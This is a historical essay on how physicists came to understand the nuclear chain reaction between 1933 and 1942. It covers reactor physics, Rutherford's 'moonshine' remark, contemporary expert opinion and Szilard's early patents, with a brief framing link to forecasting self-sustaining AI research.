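# How physicists came to recognise the nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942, and what it suggests about forecasting self-sustaining AI research

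## What decides whether a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself?

A nuclear chain reaction is a series of reactions in which each one releases the neutrons that cause the next. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceived of one in 1933. That same year Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called hopes of practical atomic power "moonshine" in an interview, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. On 2 December 1942 a stack of uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago sustained a chain reaction for the first time. People who forecast artificial intelligence are interested in those nine years because AI systems that speed up AI research might also form a feedback loop that sustains itself only above some threshold. Whether a chain reaction in uranium reaches its threshold depends on how many of the neutrons released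 by one round of splitting nuclei go on to split another nucleus.

### Nuclei, neutrons and uranium

Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, a tight cluster of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. The number of protons determines the element. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. The number in each name is the total number of protons and neutrons. The isotopes are chemically identical but react very differently to neutrons.

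The experimenters whom Rutherford had in mind fired protons and other charged particles at nuclei, which repelled them. Even fast particles hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus, it may cause fission, in which the nucleus splits into two large fragments and releases energy and a few neutrons. If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 underwent fission, the energy released would equal that of about 20,000 short tons of TNT.

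Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 account of the American bomb project, lists four possible fates for a neutron. It can escape from the uranium, be captured by uranium without causing fission, be captured by an impurity, or cause a fission. The chain reaction sustains itself if fission produces a surplus of neutrons larger than the losses from the other three processes.

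How often each of these happens depends on cross sections. A cross section measures how likely a nucleus is to react in a given way with a passing neutron. Physicists express it as an area, in units called barns, as if the nucleus were a target of that size. It varies with the isotope, the type of reaction and the speed of the neutron. For slow neutrons, the US Department of Energy training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* gives uranium-235 a fission cross section of 582 barns and a total absorption cross section of 694 barns. Uranium-238 has an absorption cross section of only 2.71 barns for slow neutrons, but natural uranium contains about 140 times as much uranium-238 as uranium-235.

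### From neutrons per fission to the multiplication factor

Neutrons per fission, written ν (the Greek letter nu), is the average number of neutrons released when one nucleus splits. For uranium-235 and slow neutrons, the modern figure is 2.42. Each fission uses up only one neutron, but uranium releases fewer than 2.42 for each neutron it absorbs, because some of the absorbed neutrons cause no fission.

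Neutrons per absorption, η (eta), takes those wasted neutrons into account:

η = ν × (fission cross section ÷ total absorption cross section)

For pure uranium-235 this gives 2.42 × 582 ÷ 694, or about 2.03. The figure for natural uranium is much lower. Weighting the same cross sections by each isotope's share shows that, of every 100 slow neutrons natural uranium absorbs, uranium-238 captures about 36 and only about 54 cause a fission. Those 54 fissions yield about 131 new neutrons, so η is about 1.3, and absorption in the uranium itself has removed most of the apparent surplus.

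Both ν and η describe uranium. The multiplication factor, k, describes a whole assembly, with its graphite, its impurities and its outer surface: it is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. An assembly is critical when k equals one and the reaction just sustains itself. Below one (subcritical) the reaction dies out, and above one (supercritical) it grows. In an assembly that works with slow neutrons, k is a product:

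k = η × ε × p × f × L

Here ε, the fast-fission factor, accounts for the small gain from neutrons that split a nucleus while they are still fast; it is about 1.03 in most reactors with lumps or rods of fuel. The factor p is the share of neutrons that escape resonance capture, the absorption of neutrons of particular intermediate energies by uranium-238. Of the neutrons that escape resonance capture and are absorbed inside the assembly, f is the share absorbed by the uranium rather than by the graphite, the impurities or the structure. L is the share of neutrons that do not leak out.

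The training text describes what happens to 1,000 neutrons over one generation in an imaginary reactor that is exactly critical. It counts leakage in two stages because neutrons can escape both before and after they slow down.

| What happens | Factor | Neutrons afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The generation begins | | 1,000 |
| Fast neutrons cause some extra fissions | ε = 1.04 | 1,040 |
| 140 fast neutrons leak out | 0.865 | 900 |
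| Resonance capture takes 180 | p = 0.80 | 720 |
| 100 slow neutrons leak out | 0.861 | 620 |
| Materials other than the fuel absorb 125 | f = 0.799 | 495 |
| The fuel absorbs 495 and releases new neutrons | η = 2.02 | 1,000 |

This reactor loses half its neutrons and still breaks even because its η is 2.02. If η were 1.3, as it is for natural uranium, and everything else stayed the same, the 495 neutrons would yield only about 650, too few to sustain the reaction. With natural uranium, which was what physicists had in 1939, a reaction can sustain itself only if less than a quarter of the neutrons are lost to all the other factors combined.

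### How to lose fewer neutrons

Fission releases neutrons with energies of millions of electronvolts, but neutrons are most likely to split uranium-235 once they have slowed to less than one electronvolt. As they slow, they must all pass through the range from roughly 6 to 200 electronvolts, where uranium-238 captures neutrons most readily.

The remedy is a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons so that they cause fission more readily. Neutrons slow by bouncing off nuclei, and they lose the most energy when they hit nuclei about as light as themselves. A moderator must also absorb few neutrons, which rules out lithium and boron. Helium is ruled out because it is a gas that forms no compounds. That left hydrogen, its heavier isotope deuterium (the hydrogen of heavy water), beryllium and carbon. Carbon had a large practical advantage because American industry was already making hundreds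 of tons of graphite a year, though none of it was pure enough. Calculations put the tolerable level of many impurities in both the graphite and the uranium at a few parts per million.

The arrangement of the uranium and graphite matters as well as the materials themselves. If they are mixed evenly, a neutron slows down among uranium-238 nuclei and is likely to meet one at an energy at which uranium-238 readily absorbs neutrons. Fermi and Szilard proposed placing lumps of uranium in a lattice of graphite. Many neutrons then leave a lump while still fast, slow down past those energies in the graphite, where there is no uranium-238 to absorb them, and re-enter the uranium as slow neutrons.

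A larger assembly loses a smaller fraction of its neutrons to leakage, because neutrons escape through the surface while fission produces them throughout the volume. A sphere's surface area grows with the square of its radius and its volume with the cube, so doubling the radius halves the surface area per unit of volume. L therefore gets closer to one as the assembly grows, and the size at which k reaches one is the critical size.

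A larger assembly does not reduce the share of neutrons lost in other ways. Capture in uranium-238 and in impurities happens throughout the volume, as fission does, so both increase in proportion to it. If the product of the first four factors (written k∞, the value of k for an assembly of infinite size) is below one, no quantity of material can sustain a chain reaction. Someone who doubted in 1940 that a chain reaction could be achieved might therefore have thought either that the critical size was impractically large or that there was no critical size at all. According to the chapter at Nuclear Weapon Archive, the constants were so uncertain that estimates of the critical size differed widely.

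### What happens on either side of one

One neutron becomes an average of kⁿ neutrons after n generations. After 100 generations, the average is about 0.37 if k is 0.99, 1 if k is 1, and 2.7 if k is 1.01. After 1,000 generations, it is about 0.00004 if k is 0.99 and 21,000 if k is 1.01, so a difference of 0.02 in k changes the number of neutrons by a factor of nearly 500 million.

The physicist Edward Teller recalled a much cruder version of this arithmetic in *Szilárd working on a chain reaction*, filmed in 1996. He said Szilard came to see him in Washington at the very end of January 1939. If each neutron led to two, there would be a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. Teller added that nobody yet knew whether fission released any extra neutrons.

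It would be easy to conclude from the formula that an assembly gives no sign of what it can do until k passes one. That is wrong, so long as something keeps supplying neutrons. Suppose a source adds S neutrons in every generation. At any moment the assembly then contains the S new ones, plus kS descendants of the batch before, plus k²S of the batch before that, and so on. For k below one the sum S(1 + k + k² + …) settles at

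S ÷ (1 − k)

Fission multiplies the source by 1/(1 − k), an effect reactor engineers call subcritical multiplication. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* gives an example in which a source of 100 neutrons per generation produces a steady 250 when k is 0.6, a multiplier of 2.5. The multiplier reaches 71.4 at k = 0.986, according to DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), and 1,000 at k = 0.999. At k = 1, the neutron count rises without limit for as long as the source keeps adding neutrons.

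The builders in Chicago relied on this. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so their pile (a stack of uranium and moderator) had its own source of neutrons. Each night they left indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and each morning they measured its activity. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report kept secret until 1951, lists the foil's activity as 42 counts a minute when the pile was 15 layers high, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54.

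The raw counts are a poor basis for a forecast. They rose elevenfold over 21 layers and then nearly tripled in the last three. Part of the rise was also unrelated to approaching criticality, because the count at the centre grows with the square of the radius even if the lattice has a k∞ of exactly one. Fermi therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. That ratio would have stayed constant in a lattice with a k∞ of one and risen in a lattice with a lower k∞. Instead it fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36 and 9.5 at layer 54, along a curve that reached zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57, with k slightly above one.

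The counts indicated that the threshold was approaching well before it was reached, but interpreting them required the theory. Without the formula, an observer would have seen only that the counts were rising. Experimenters at the National Criticality Experiments Research Center in Nevada still use a similar method when they bring nuclear material together, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021). They plot the reciprocal of the multiplication and extrapolate to the point where it would reach zero.

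### A pile is not a slow bomb

When k is above one, a pile's output grows exponentially, but the growth can be slow. In Chicago the output doubled about once a minute, because a small percentage of the neutrons come late. Fission releases most of its neutrons at once (prompt neutrons), but some of the fragments emit a few more only after they have undergone radioactive decay (delayed neutrons). While k exceeds one only with the help of the delayed neutrons, their delay limits how fast the output can grow. Fermi found it rather easy to hold the pile steady by hand. Every so often an operator moved a strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, a centimetre or two in or out.

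A bomb needs k above one on prompt neutrons alone. It also has to complete enough generations of fission before the heat blows the material apart and stops the reaction. A moderator is no use in a bomb because neutrons take too long to slow down and the moderator would weigh too much (Hayes, 2017, *Applications of Nuclear Physics*). A bomb therefore has to run on fast neutrons, and most of the uranium-238 has to be removed.

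Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 was a daunting task in 1940. Chemical methods could not separate them, their masses differ by little more than one per cent, and nobody had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. Common guesses for the critical size of a bomb ranged from one to one hundred kilograms of uranium-235, whereas a pile of natural uranium would almost certainly need tons of both metal and moderator.

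Whether a pile worked would therefore not settle whether a bomb was possible. A pile could make the explosive for a bomb, though it could not be a bomb itself. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which physicists expected to undergo fission as readily as uranium-235. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists could hope to extract it from used uranium without separating any isotopes.

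### Chronology, 1932 to 1942

- 1932: James Chadwick discovers the neutron.
- 1933: Rutherford dismisses practical atomic power.
- 1933: Szilard conceives of a neutron chain reaction.
- 1934: Szilard applies for a patent on the idea.
- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, find barium in uranium that they have bombarded with neutrons.
- 3 January 1939: Otto Frisch tells Niels Bohr of the result, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.
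- 25 January 1939: Szilard writes to the financier Lewis Strauss that fission revives his hopes and fears of 1934 and 1935.
- March 1939: Fermi tells US Navy representatives that a controlled or an explosive reaction might be possible.
- Spring 1939: teams in Paris and New York find that fission releases further neutrons.
- August 1939: Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt about uranium.
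- 1940: tests on separated samples show that slow neutrons split uranium-235.
- Summer 1940: it is still open whether any arrangement will chain-react, as Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, later recorded.
- 1940 to 1941: physicists in Britain study a uranium-235 bomb and conclude that it is feasible.
- July 1941: work on uranium-graphite lattices starts at Columbia University, by the account in ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File*.
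- December 1941: Arthur Compton takes charge of the American chain-reaction programme.
- February 1942: the pile work moves to the new Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.
- July 1942: results from small piles allow the group to choose a design for a critical one.
- October and November 1942: the group builds Chicago Pile-1.
- 2 December 1942: the pile sustains a chain reaction.
- 12 December 1942: the group runs it at about 200 watts.

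## What did Rutherford and other experts dismiss between 1933 and 1938?

Rutherford called hopes of atomic power moonshine on 11 September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. He was opening a discussion of atomic transmutation, the changing of one element into another. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had achieved this the year before in Rutherford's own laboratory, the Cavendish in Cambridge, by splitting lithium nuclei in two with accelerated protons. A writer in *Reynolds News* looked forward to "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a survey of four decades of statements about atomic energy, suggests that irritation with this kind of speculation probably prompted Rutherford's remark.

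### The surviving versions

Newspapers printed versions of the remark that differ widely in what they rule out. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reproduces the report in *The Times* of 12 September. In that report, Rutherford granted that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton brought in. On average, though, he did not expect "to obtain energy in this way", and he said that people who hoped to draw power from transforming atoms were talking moonshine. "In this way" refers to firing protons, but the moonshine sentence is more general.

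Badash and colleagues quote a much narrower version from the same day's *New York Times*. According to that version, anyone who said we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. This claim, which was only about what was possible in 1933, was true.

Other versions are blunter. In *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the *Nature* correspondent A. F. summarised the warning as "such expectations are the merest moonshine", without mentioning present means. The quotations website Today in Science History gives a wording in which the energy from breaking down the atom is "a very poor kind of thing". It credits both *The Times* and the *New York Herald Tribune*, but the *Herald Tribune* is the likelier origin because the wording does not match the text from *The Times* on Backreaction.

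Rutherford's remark became more categorical as newspapers abroad repeated it. A cable from London to New Zealand reported him as saying that experiments had proved the hope of releasing great energy by splitting atoms "to be moonshine". Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) ran it under the heading "Ideas prove moonshine", Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) under "A theory exploded" and Stratford Evening Post's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) under "Scientists' hopes blasted". Rutherford did not claim in any of the London or New York wordings that an experiment had settled the matter. In October the *Calgary Daily Herald* printed a story headed "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible". Yet in that story, as quoted on the page *Ernest Rutherford*, he allowed that the knowledge might some day be of practical value, though "there is no indication of it yet".

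It is hard to say which sentence Rutherford spoke at Leicester. *The Manhattan Project* places the remark in an interview. If he talked to reporters as well as to the meeting, he may have made the point more than once, which would explain why the same day's papers printed two such different sentences. His biographer John Campbell warns in *Quotes By and About Rutherford* that quotations from him change with time and country and often lose their context. In *England 1933* (1967), a typescript of his recollections, Szilard remembered the remark without any qualification. He was pondering it in the autumn of 1933 when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The qualified wording is probably closest to Rutherford's considered opinion, because it agrees with what he said at greater length in 1936.

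### The price of splitting a lithium nucleus

Rutherford had doubted atomic power for about twenty years, but his reason had changed. In lectures in the United States in 1914, he pointed out that radioactive atoms release their energy spontaneously and that every attempt to alter the rate had failed. He repeated the point about ten years before Leicester, in a speech that Time's *England's Intelligentsia* reported. Cockcroft and Walton's machine removed that objection, at least for lithium, because it could make nuclei release energy on demand. Rutherford's remaining objection was that the process used more energy than it released.

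He gave the figures in January 1936, in a lecture for the bicentenary of the birth of James Watt, the improver of the steam engine. A lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts when it splits, but only about one proton in 10⁸ (a hundred million) manages to split one. A proton that has been through one million volts carries one million electronvolts. So, for each nucleus split:

energy in = 10⁸ protons × 10⁶ electronvolts = 10¹⁴ electronvolts

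energy out = 1.7 × 10⁷ electronvolts

The input is about six million times the output. This counts only the energy that ends up in the protons, so the machine's total input is even larger.

The conclusion does not depend on the exact hit rate. *The Manhattan Project* gives a rate of one in a million for high-speed particles, and at that rate the energy input would still be about 60,000 times the output. To break even at one million volts, one proton in every 17 would have to split a nucleus.

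Physicists also had no obvious way to close the gap. Rutherford noted that protons of one million volts cause far more transmutations than protons of 20,000 volts, but accelerating each of the faster protons takes fifty times as much energy. Heavier elements were harder to disintegrate, because a nucleus with more protons repels an incoming proton more strongly. At the Leicester meeting, Mark Oliphant, another Cavendish physicist, reported that bombardment below 220 kilovolts hardly disintegrated the heavy elements.

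There was also no prospect that one split nucleus would set off the next. Lithium hit by a proton turns into two alpha particles (helium nuclei). These carry a positive charge, so other nuclei repel them too, and the experimenter has to supply a fresh proton for every further attempt. Rutherford argued more generally that nuclei lie so far apart that the break-up of one would probably not affect its neighbours. According to an online history from the American Institute of Physics, every nuclear experiment of the 1930s used far more energy than it released. Rutherford's argument was sound for charged particles, and no later discovery has overturned it for the machines he was talking about.

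### What the arithmetic left out

The argument rests on two premises: nearly all the projectiles miss, and the experimenter pays for every reaction separately. Neutrons threatened both.

Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory, so Rutherford knew about it when he spoke. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, he forecast at Leicester, shortly before the warning about moonshine, that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". Nuclei do not repel neutrons, so a supply of them would solve the problem of the misses. But producing neutrons was also wasteful. One method was to fire alpha particles at beryllium, and almost all of those missed because they are charged.

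Enrico Fermi's group in Rome then found that slow neutrons transform nuclei much more readily than fast ones. This impressed Rutherford. In the Watt lecture of January 1936, after giving his figures for protons, he told his audience more hopefully that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, "if only a method could be found of producing slow neutrons in ..." with little energy. He had thus publicly identified an energy-efficient source of neutrons as the missing requirement.

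Lev Landau, a Soviet theorist, had apparently gone further two years earlier. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it looked that way with charged particles, but that if somebody one day found "a reaction initiated by neutrons that releases secondary neutrons, one is all set". That is the principle of the chain reaction. The evidence for this statement is weaker than for the others of the period, because it comes from remarks by the physicist Rudolf Peierls in symposium proceedings published in 1979, long after the outcome was known. It is reasonable to believe that Landau reasoned along these lines, but the exact wording may not be reliable.

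A reaction of the kind Landau described would remove the second premise, because some of the reactions would need no energy from the experimenter. While k is below one, each reaction the experimenter starts leads to 1/(1 − k) reactions in total, by the same formula as for a neutron source in a subcritical pile. Suppose that starting the first reaction takes as much energy as splitting a lithium nucleus with protons, and that all the reactions release equal energy. At k = 0.99, each reaction started leads to a hundred in total, but the energy input is still about 60,000 times the output. To break even, k would have to be within about two ten-millionths of one. At k = 1 or above, the reactions sustain themselves, so the energy needed to start the first one no longer matters.

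So Rutherford's conclusion would have held despite almost any improvement short of a self-sustaining reaction. Better aim, higher voltages and even a modest amount of multiplication would have left atomic power impractical. His argument could therefore be right about every process known in 1933 without applying to a chain reaction.

### What other scientists thought

The *New York Herald Tribune* ran an Associated Press story on the speech that included the opinions of American scientists. I. I. Rabi and Victor La Mer of Columbia University and Samuel Lind of the University of Minnesota agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who was building cyclotrons (circular particle accelerators) at Berkeley, was not sure of success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship" and planned to keep trying. H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, did not believe that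 scientists had finished discovering new fundamental principles.

These were just the five men a news agency happened to ask, so their three-to-two split is weak evidence of what experts in general thought, and none of them gave a probability or a date. Their reasons are more useful. Lawrence accepted Rutherford's framing and hoped to do better within it, which on the figures above would have meant improving his aim several million times over. Sheldon offered no mechanism, but his objection was better because Rutherford's arithmetic didn't cover processes nobody had found.

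Albert Einstein sided with the sceptics. In December 1934 he lectured to more than 400 people in Pittsburgh, an event described in *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence*. The next day's *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". He compared particle bombardment to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, repeating the argument that most of the particles miss.

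A year later Frédéric Joliot-Curie took the opposite view in Stockholm, where he and his wife Irène were receiving the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making new radioactive elements. Given how fast the science was moving, he said, researchers who could build up and break down elements at will would also learn to produce "transformations of an explosive character; veritable chemical chain reactions". He named no reaction that would do this and was extrapolating from the general pace of progress. But he was predicting a process that spreads by itself, whereas Lawrence had been thinking about hitting nuclei more accurately.

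The British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars draw on the energy within atoms, and wondered whether people would learn to use it. By 1935 he considered practical use no more than "a dream for idle moments", though he still found the prospect ominous because of what unlimited energy would mean in a war.

Bohr was even more pessimistic, and his opinion matters more than most because it did not depend on charged particles. In January 1936 he described to the Royal Danish Academy what happens when neutrons as well as charged particles penetrate a nucleus. He thought that impacts far more violent than physicists could then produce might make the nucleus throw out several particles at once, or make the whole nucleus explode. He did not expect this to bring practical energy any closer, and added that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this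 goal seems to become".

Bohr's mistake is easier to identify than Rutherford's. Bohr considered neutrons and even imagined a nucleus exploding, but he assumed that this would take a very energetic collision. Uranium-235 can split when it absorbs a neutron with almost no kinetic energy. An expert who followed Bohr's reasoning would have looked for the effect at much higher energies than it requires.

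Opinion had changed little by the eve of the discovery of fission. H. C. Dickinson, who ran the Heat and Power Division at the US National Bureau of Standards, wrote a chapter of a government report on energy published in January 1939. He calculated that turning a pound of hydrogen into helium could run a 1,000-horsepower motor for fifteen years. Yet he classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically" because accelerators were so inefficient.

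### Did Rutherford believe what he said?

John Jenkin, a historian of science, has argued that Rutherford's dismissals were at least partly insincere. In the article that Backreaction summarises, Jenkin maintains that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock nuclear energy, and that his later dismissals were a deliberate policy to disguise and postpone the prospect of a terrible new weapon.

There is some evidence for this. In a public lecture in 1916, Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he took aside Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and told him that experiments on nuclear transformation might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey, who thought Rutherford had been serious, later confirmed the story to the historian Ronald Clark. Badash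 and colleagues are less sure and allow that the remark may have been idle chatter.

Other evidence counts against a policy of concealment. In 1922 Rutherford wrote to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that there was no cause for alarm, because if large-scale atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as ours. "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he added. He would probably have admitted any worry in a private letter, although this one predates the discovery of the neutron by ten years. The Watt lecture is stronger evidence against Jenkin's theory. If Rutherford had wanted to hide the possibility of getting energy from neutrons, he would hardly have described it to a public audience and then published it in *Nature* in January 1936.

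The simpler reading is that Rutherford meant what he said about accelerators, disliked loose talk and kept an open mind about neutrons. His remarks to another audience in November 1936 suggest he was not certain that there was nothing to foresee. He said that even the most imaginative scientist could rarely foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery, and proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to watch for harmful applications.

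### Did anybody expect a new process?

Badash and colleagues attribute the general disbelief to a shared limit on what people could imagine. They argue that the optimists all hoped to make known processes more efficient, and that nobody anticipated a new phenomenon such as fission. No scientist was prepared to believe that an atom could break off large pieces. In four decades of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei emit electrons, protons and alpha particles, but nothing larger.

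Much of the record concerns machines that accelerate particles. Lawrence wanted to aim the particles better. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hoped for success with a ten-million-volt generator, and Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin had gone up a Swiss mountain to accelerate particles with lightning. Einstein and Dickinson thought the same sort of machine was hopeless.

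But this explanation is too broad. It doesn't fit Sheldon, who expected new principles without knowing what they would be, or Joliot-Curie, who expected chain reactions. If Peierls remembered correctly, it doesn't fit Landau either, because Landau specified what the new reaction would have to do. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that nobody in published discussion before 1939 named a particular nucleus and gave a reason to think it would react in this way. Szilard, who had thought hardest about the question, was keeping his ideas secret.

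Badash and colleagues reason that physicists had to detach large chunks from heavy atoms to benefit from the conversion of mass to energy. But large fragments alone would not have been enough. Fission does release more energy than splitting lithium, about 200 million electronvolts against 17 million. Yet with that figure in Rutherford's calculation, and the same protons and hit rate, the energy input is still half a million times the output. The reaction also had to release neutrons.

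Several of the other ingredients were already familiar. Chemists, especially Nikolai Semenov's group in Leningrad, had studied branching chain reactions since the 1920s. Measurements of atomic masses were accurate enough to show that heavy nuclei would release energy if they broke up. Robert Millikan, the American physicist who led Caltech, had pointed this out in 1928 but saw no reason to worry, because the elements in question made up less than one per cent of all matter. He overlooked how much ore even one per cent of the earth's crust would amount to.

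## What had Szilard worked out before fission was known?

In 1934 Szilard applied in London for patents on a chain reaction carried by neutrons, more than four years before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. He had worked out what such a nucleus would have to do and how to calculate the amount needed. He did not know which element would work, and most of the reactions he proposed cannot form a chain.

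### The idea of autumn 1933

Szilard left Berlin in the spring of 1933, soon after the Reichstag fire. In London he helped to find posts for scholars whom German universities had dismissed, and then had to choose his own work. He was tempted by biology and had never worked in nuclear physics. But he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel that H. G. Wells wrote in 1913. In it, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, and a world war in 1956 destroys the major cities with atomic bombs. The book impressed Szilard, but he took it as fiction.

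A newspaper report of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark set Szilard thinking. In *England 1933* he recalls thinking that if he could find an element that neutrons would split, and that would emit two neutrons when it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 fits this description almost exactly, since it emits about 2.03 neutrons for each one it absorbs, a ratio known as η.

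How the idea came to him is less certain, because he told the story in two ways. In one version he was strolling through London, and in the other he had stopped for a red light near Southampton Row and the idea came as he crossed. The date is also in doubt. Jardine points out in *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* that in one account Szilard saw the answer as soon as he read *The Times* on 12 September, while in the other he thought about the problem for weeks, which would put the idea in early October. She prefers October, partly because Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him away from Rutherford's lecture. According to UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, nobody knows exactly where he crossed the road.

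Szilard's American patent, *Process of Producing Radio-Active Elements* (1939), gives 12 March 1934 as the date of the first British application, which already included a chain reaction. So there is evidence from the time, as well as his later memories, that he had the idea within about six months of the Leicester meeting.

### Why he suspected beryllium

Szilard chose beryllium as his first candidate by comparing masses. If a nucleus has more mass than the pieces it could break into, breaking up releases energy. According to the masses published at the time, beryllium-9 was heavier than two helium nuclei and a neutron combined. Szilard guessed that beryllium had not already fallen apart because something held it together, and that a passing neutron might trigger the breakup.

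The published masses were wrong. Szilard blamed an error in the figure for helium, which the physicist Hans Bethe later found. Removing a neutron from beryllium takes about 1.67 million electronvolts, equivalent to one part in 5,000 of the atom's mass, so a small measurement error could make a stable nucleus look like a source of energy.

Szilard wanted to gather a large mass of beryllium and see whether it would react. The physicists he approached, including G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, were unenthusiastic. Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England", though he might in Russia, where the government would give a physicist all the money he needed. As Szilard remembered it, Blackett's objection was about funding, and he raised no specific fault in the physics.

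In the summer of 1934, St Bartholomew's Hospital in London let Szilard use its radium, and he worked with T. A. Chalmers, a physicist on the staff. Szilard reasoned that if beryllium was so easy to split, the gamma rays from radium ought to knock neutrons out of it. They exposed 25 grams of beryllium to 150 milligrams of radium and placed 100 cubic centimetres of ethyl iodide where any neutrons would reach it. The iodine became more than 15 times as radioactive as it did without the beryllium. A group at the Radium Institute repeated the experiment and got a similar result.

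The experiment worked, but it could not show whether beryllium would sustain a chain reaction, because the gamma rays supplied energy from outside. Some of radium's gamma rays carry more than 1.67 million electronvolts, enough to eject a neutron from even a stable beryllium nucleus. The experiment did give Szilard a source of slow neutrons, which he used on uranium in 1939.

### The reactions in the patent

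Szilard moved the chain reaction into a separate application on 28 June 1934, added to it in July and completed it in April 1935. It became British patent GB630,726. His main example in it is a "doublet chain", in which two reactions feed each other:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

A double neutron would be two neutrons bound together as one particle. Together, the two reactions would move one neutron from beryllium to carbon, which holds it more tightly. This would release about 3.3 million electronvolts, roughly a sixtieth of the energy from a fission.

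The energy balance is therefore favourable, but the chain cannot run, because two neutrons do not form a stable particle. Even if they did, the chain could not grow. Each double neutron that enters the cycle produces only one at the end, so k is at most one, and any leakage or stray capture brings it below one. Such a device could multiply neutrons from an outside source, but it would stop when the source was removed.

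For growth, Szilard needed a step that turned one neutron into two, and he suggested this one:

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + neutron + neutron

This reaction does occur if the incoming neutron is fast enough, but it absorbs 1.67 million electronvolts. A neutron that arrives with 2 million electronvolts can cause it once, but the two neutrons that come out share at most about a third of a million electronvolts, so neither can cause it again. Szilard had missed this because the faulty masses implied that the reaction gave out energy.

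By April 1935 Szilard was also relying on a particle made of four neutrons, and he wrote that a chain reaction required two different "isotopes of the neutron". He was wrong, because ordinary neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction in uranium.

Szilard had come closer to the truth a year earlier, when his patent application of March 1934 described "pure neutron chains", carried by ordinary neutrons alone. These chains would need what he called a metastable element, one with enough excess mass to release energy when it broke into parts. He gave uranium and thorium as examples because they emit alpha particles. The passage is missing from the published patent, and it is unclear whether Szilard or the Patent Office removed it.

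Szilard's undated typescript *Transmutation of chemical elements* uses almost the same words. It adds that a collision with a neutron might remove whatever keeps such a nucleus from breaking up, and that the nucleus would then release another neutron. This is a remarkably good abstract description of fission in uranium-235.

Metastability was a poor guide to which element to try, though, because roughly the heavier half of the periodic table would release energy by splitting. Emitting alpha particles does not show that a neutron can split a nucleus either, since uranium-238 emits them yet captures slow neutrons without fission. Szilard did not follow up the example. Instead, he went on to discuss beryllium as a fuel and named it in his claims. Elsewhere, the typescript mentions uranium as one ingredient of a mixture of elements that neutrons would make radioactive, and as an alternative to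 lead in a sheet that would give off X-rays when electrons struck it.

The typescript also describes a chain in which neutrons alternate with gamma rays. One element captures a neutron and emits gamma rays, which eject neutrons from another element. Capturing a neutron often releases several million electronvolts, so there is enough energy for this, but gamma rays nearly always lose their energy to electrons before they can eject a neutron.

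### The critical size

Szilard did better with the size of the assembly than with its fuel. He treated neutrons as particles that diffuse through matter, bouncing from nucleus to nucleus and occasionally producing a new neutron. If s is the density of neutrons at a distance r from the centre of a sphere, a steady state requires

D × d²(rs)/dr² + A × (rs) = 0

with D = aw/3 and A = w/(fa). Here w is the speed of the neutrons, a is the average distance they travel between collisions, and f is the average number of collisions it takes to produce one new neutron. The D term describes neutrons spreading outwards and the A term describes their production.

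He applied the equation to a hollow shell with a source of neutrons inside. For a solid ball in empty space, with the density taken as zero at the surface, it gives a critical radius of

R = π × a × √(f/3)

If neutrons travel 3 centimetres between collisions and it takes 100 collisions to produce a new one, the critical radius is about 54 centimetres.

Szilard correctly concluded from this that, just below the critical thickness, a weak source could give rise to a thousand or more times as many neutrons as it emitted. The Chicago group measured this effect, called subcritical multiplication, eight years later. He was also right that surrounding the shell with water or lead would reduce the critical thickness by scattering escaping neutrons back, and that above the critical thickness, as he wrote, one could produce an explosion.

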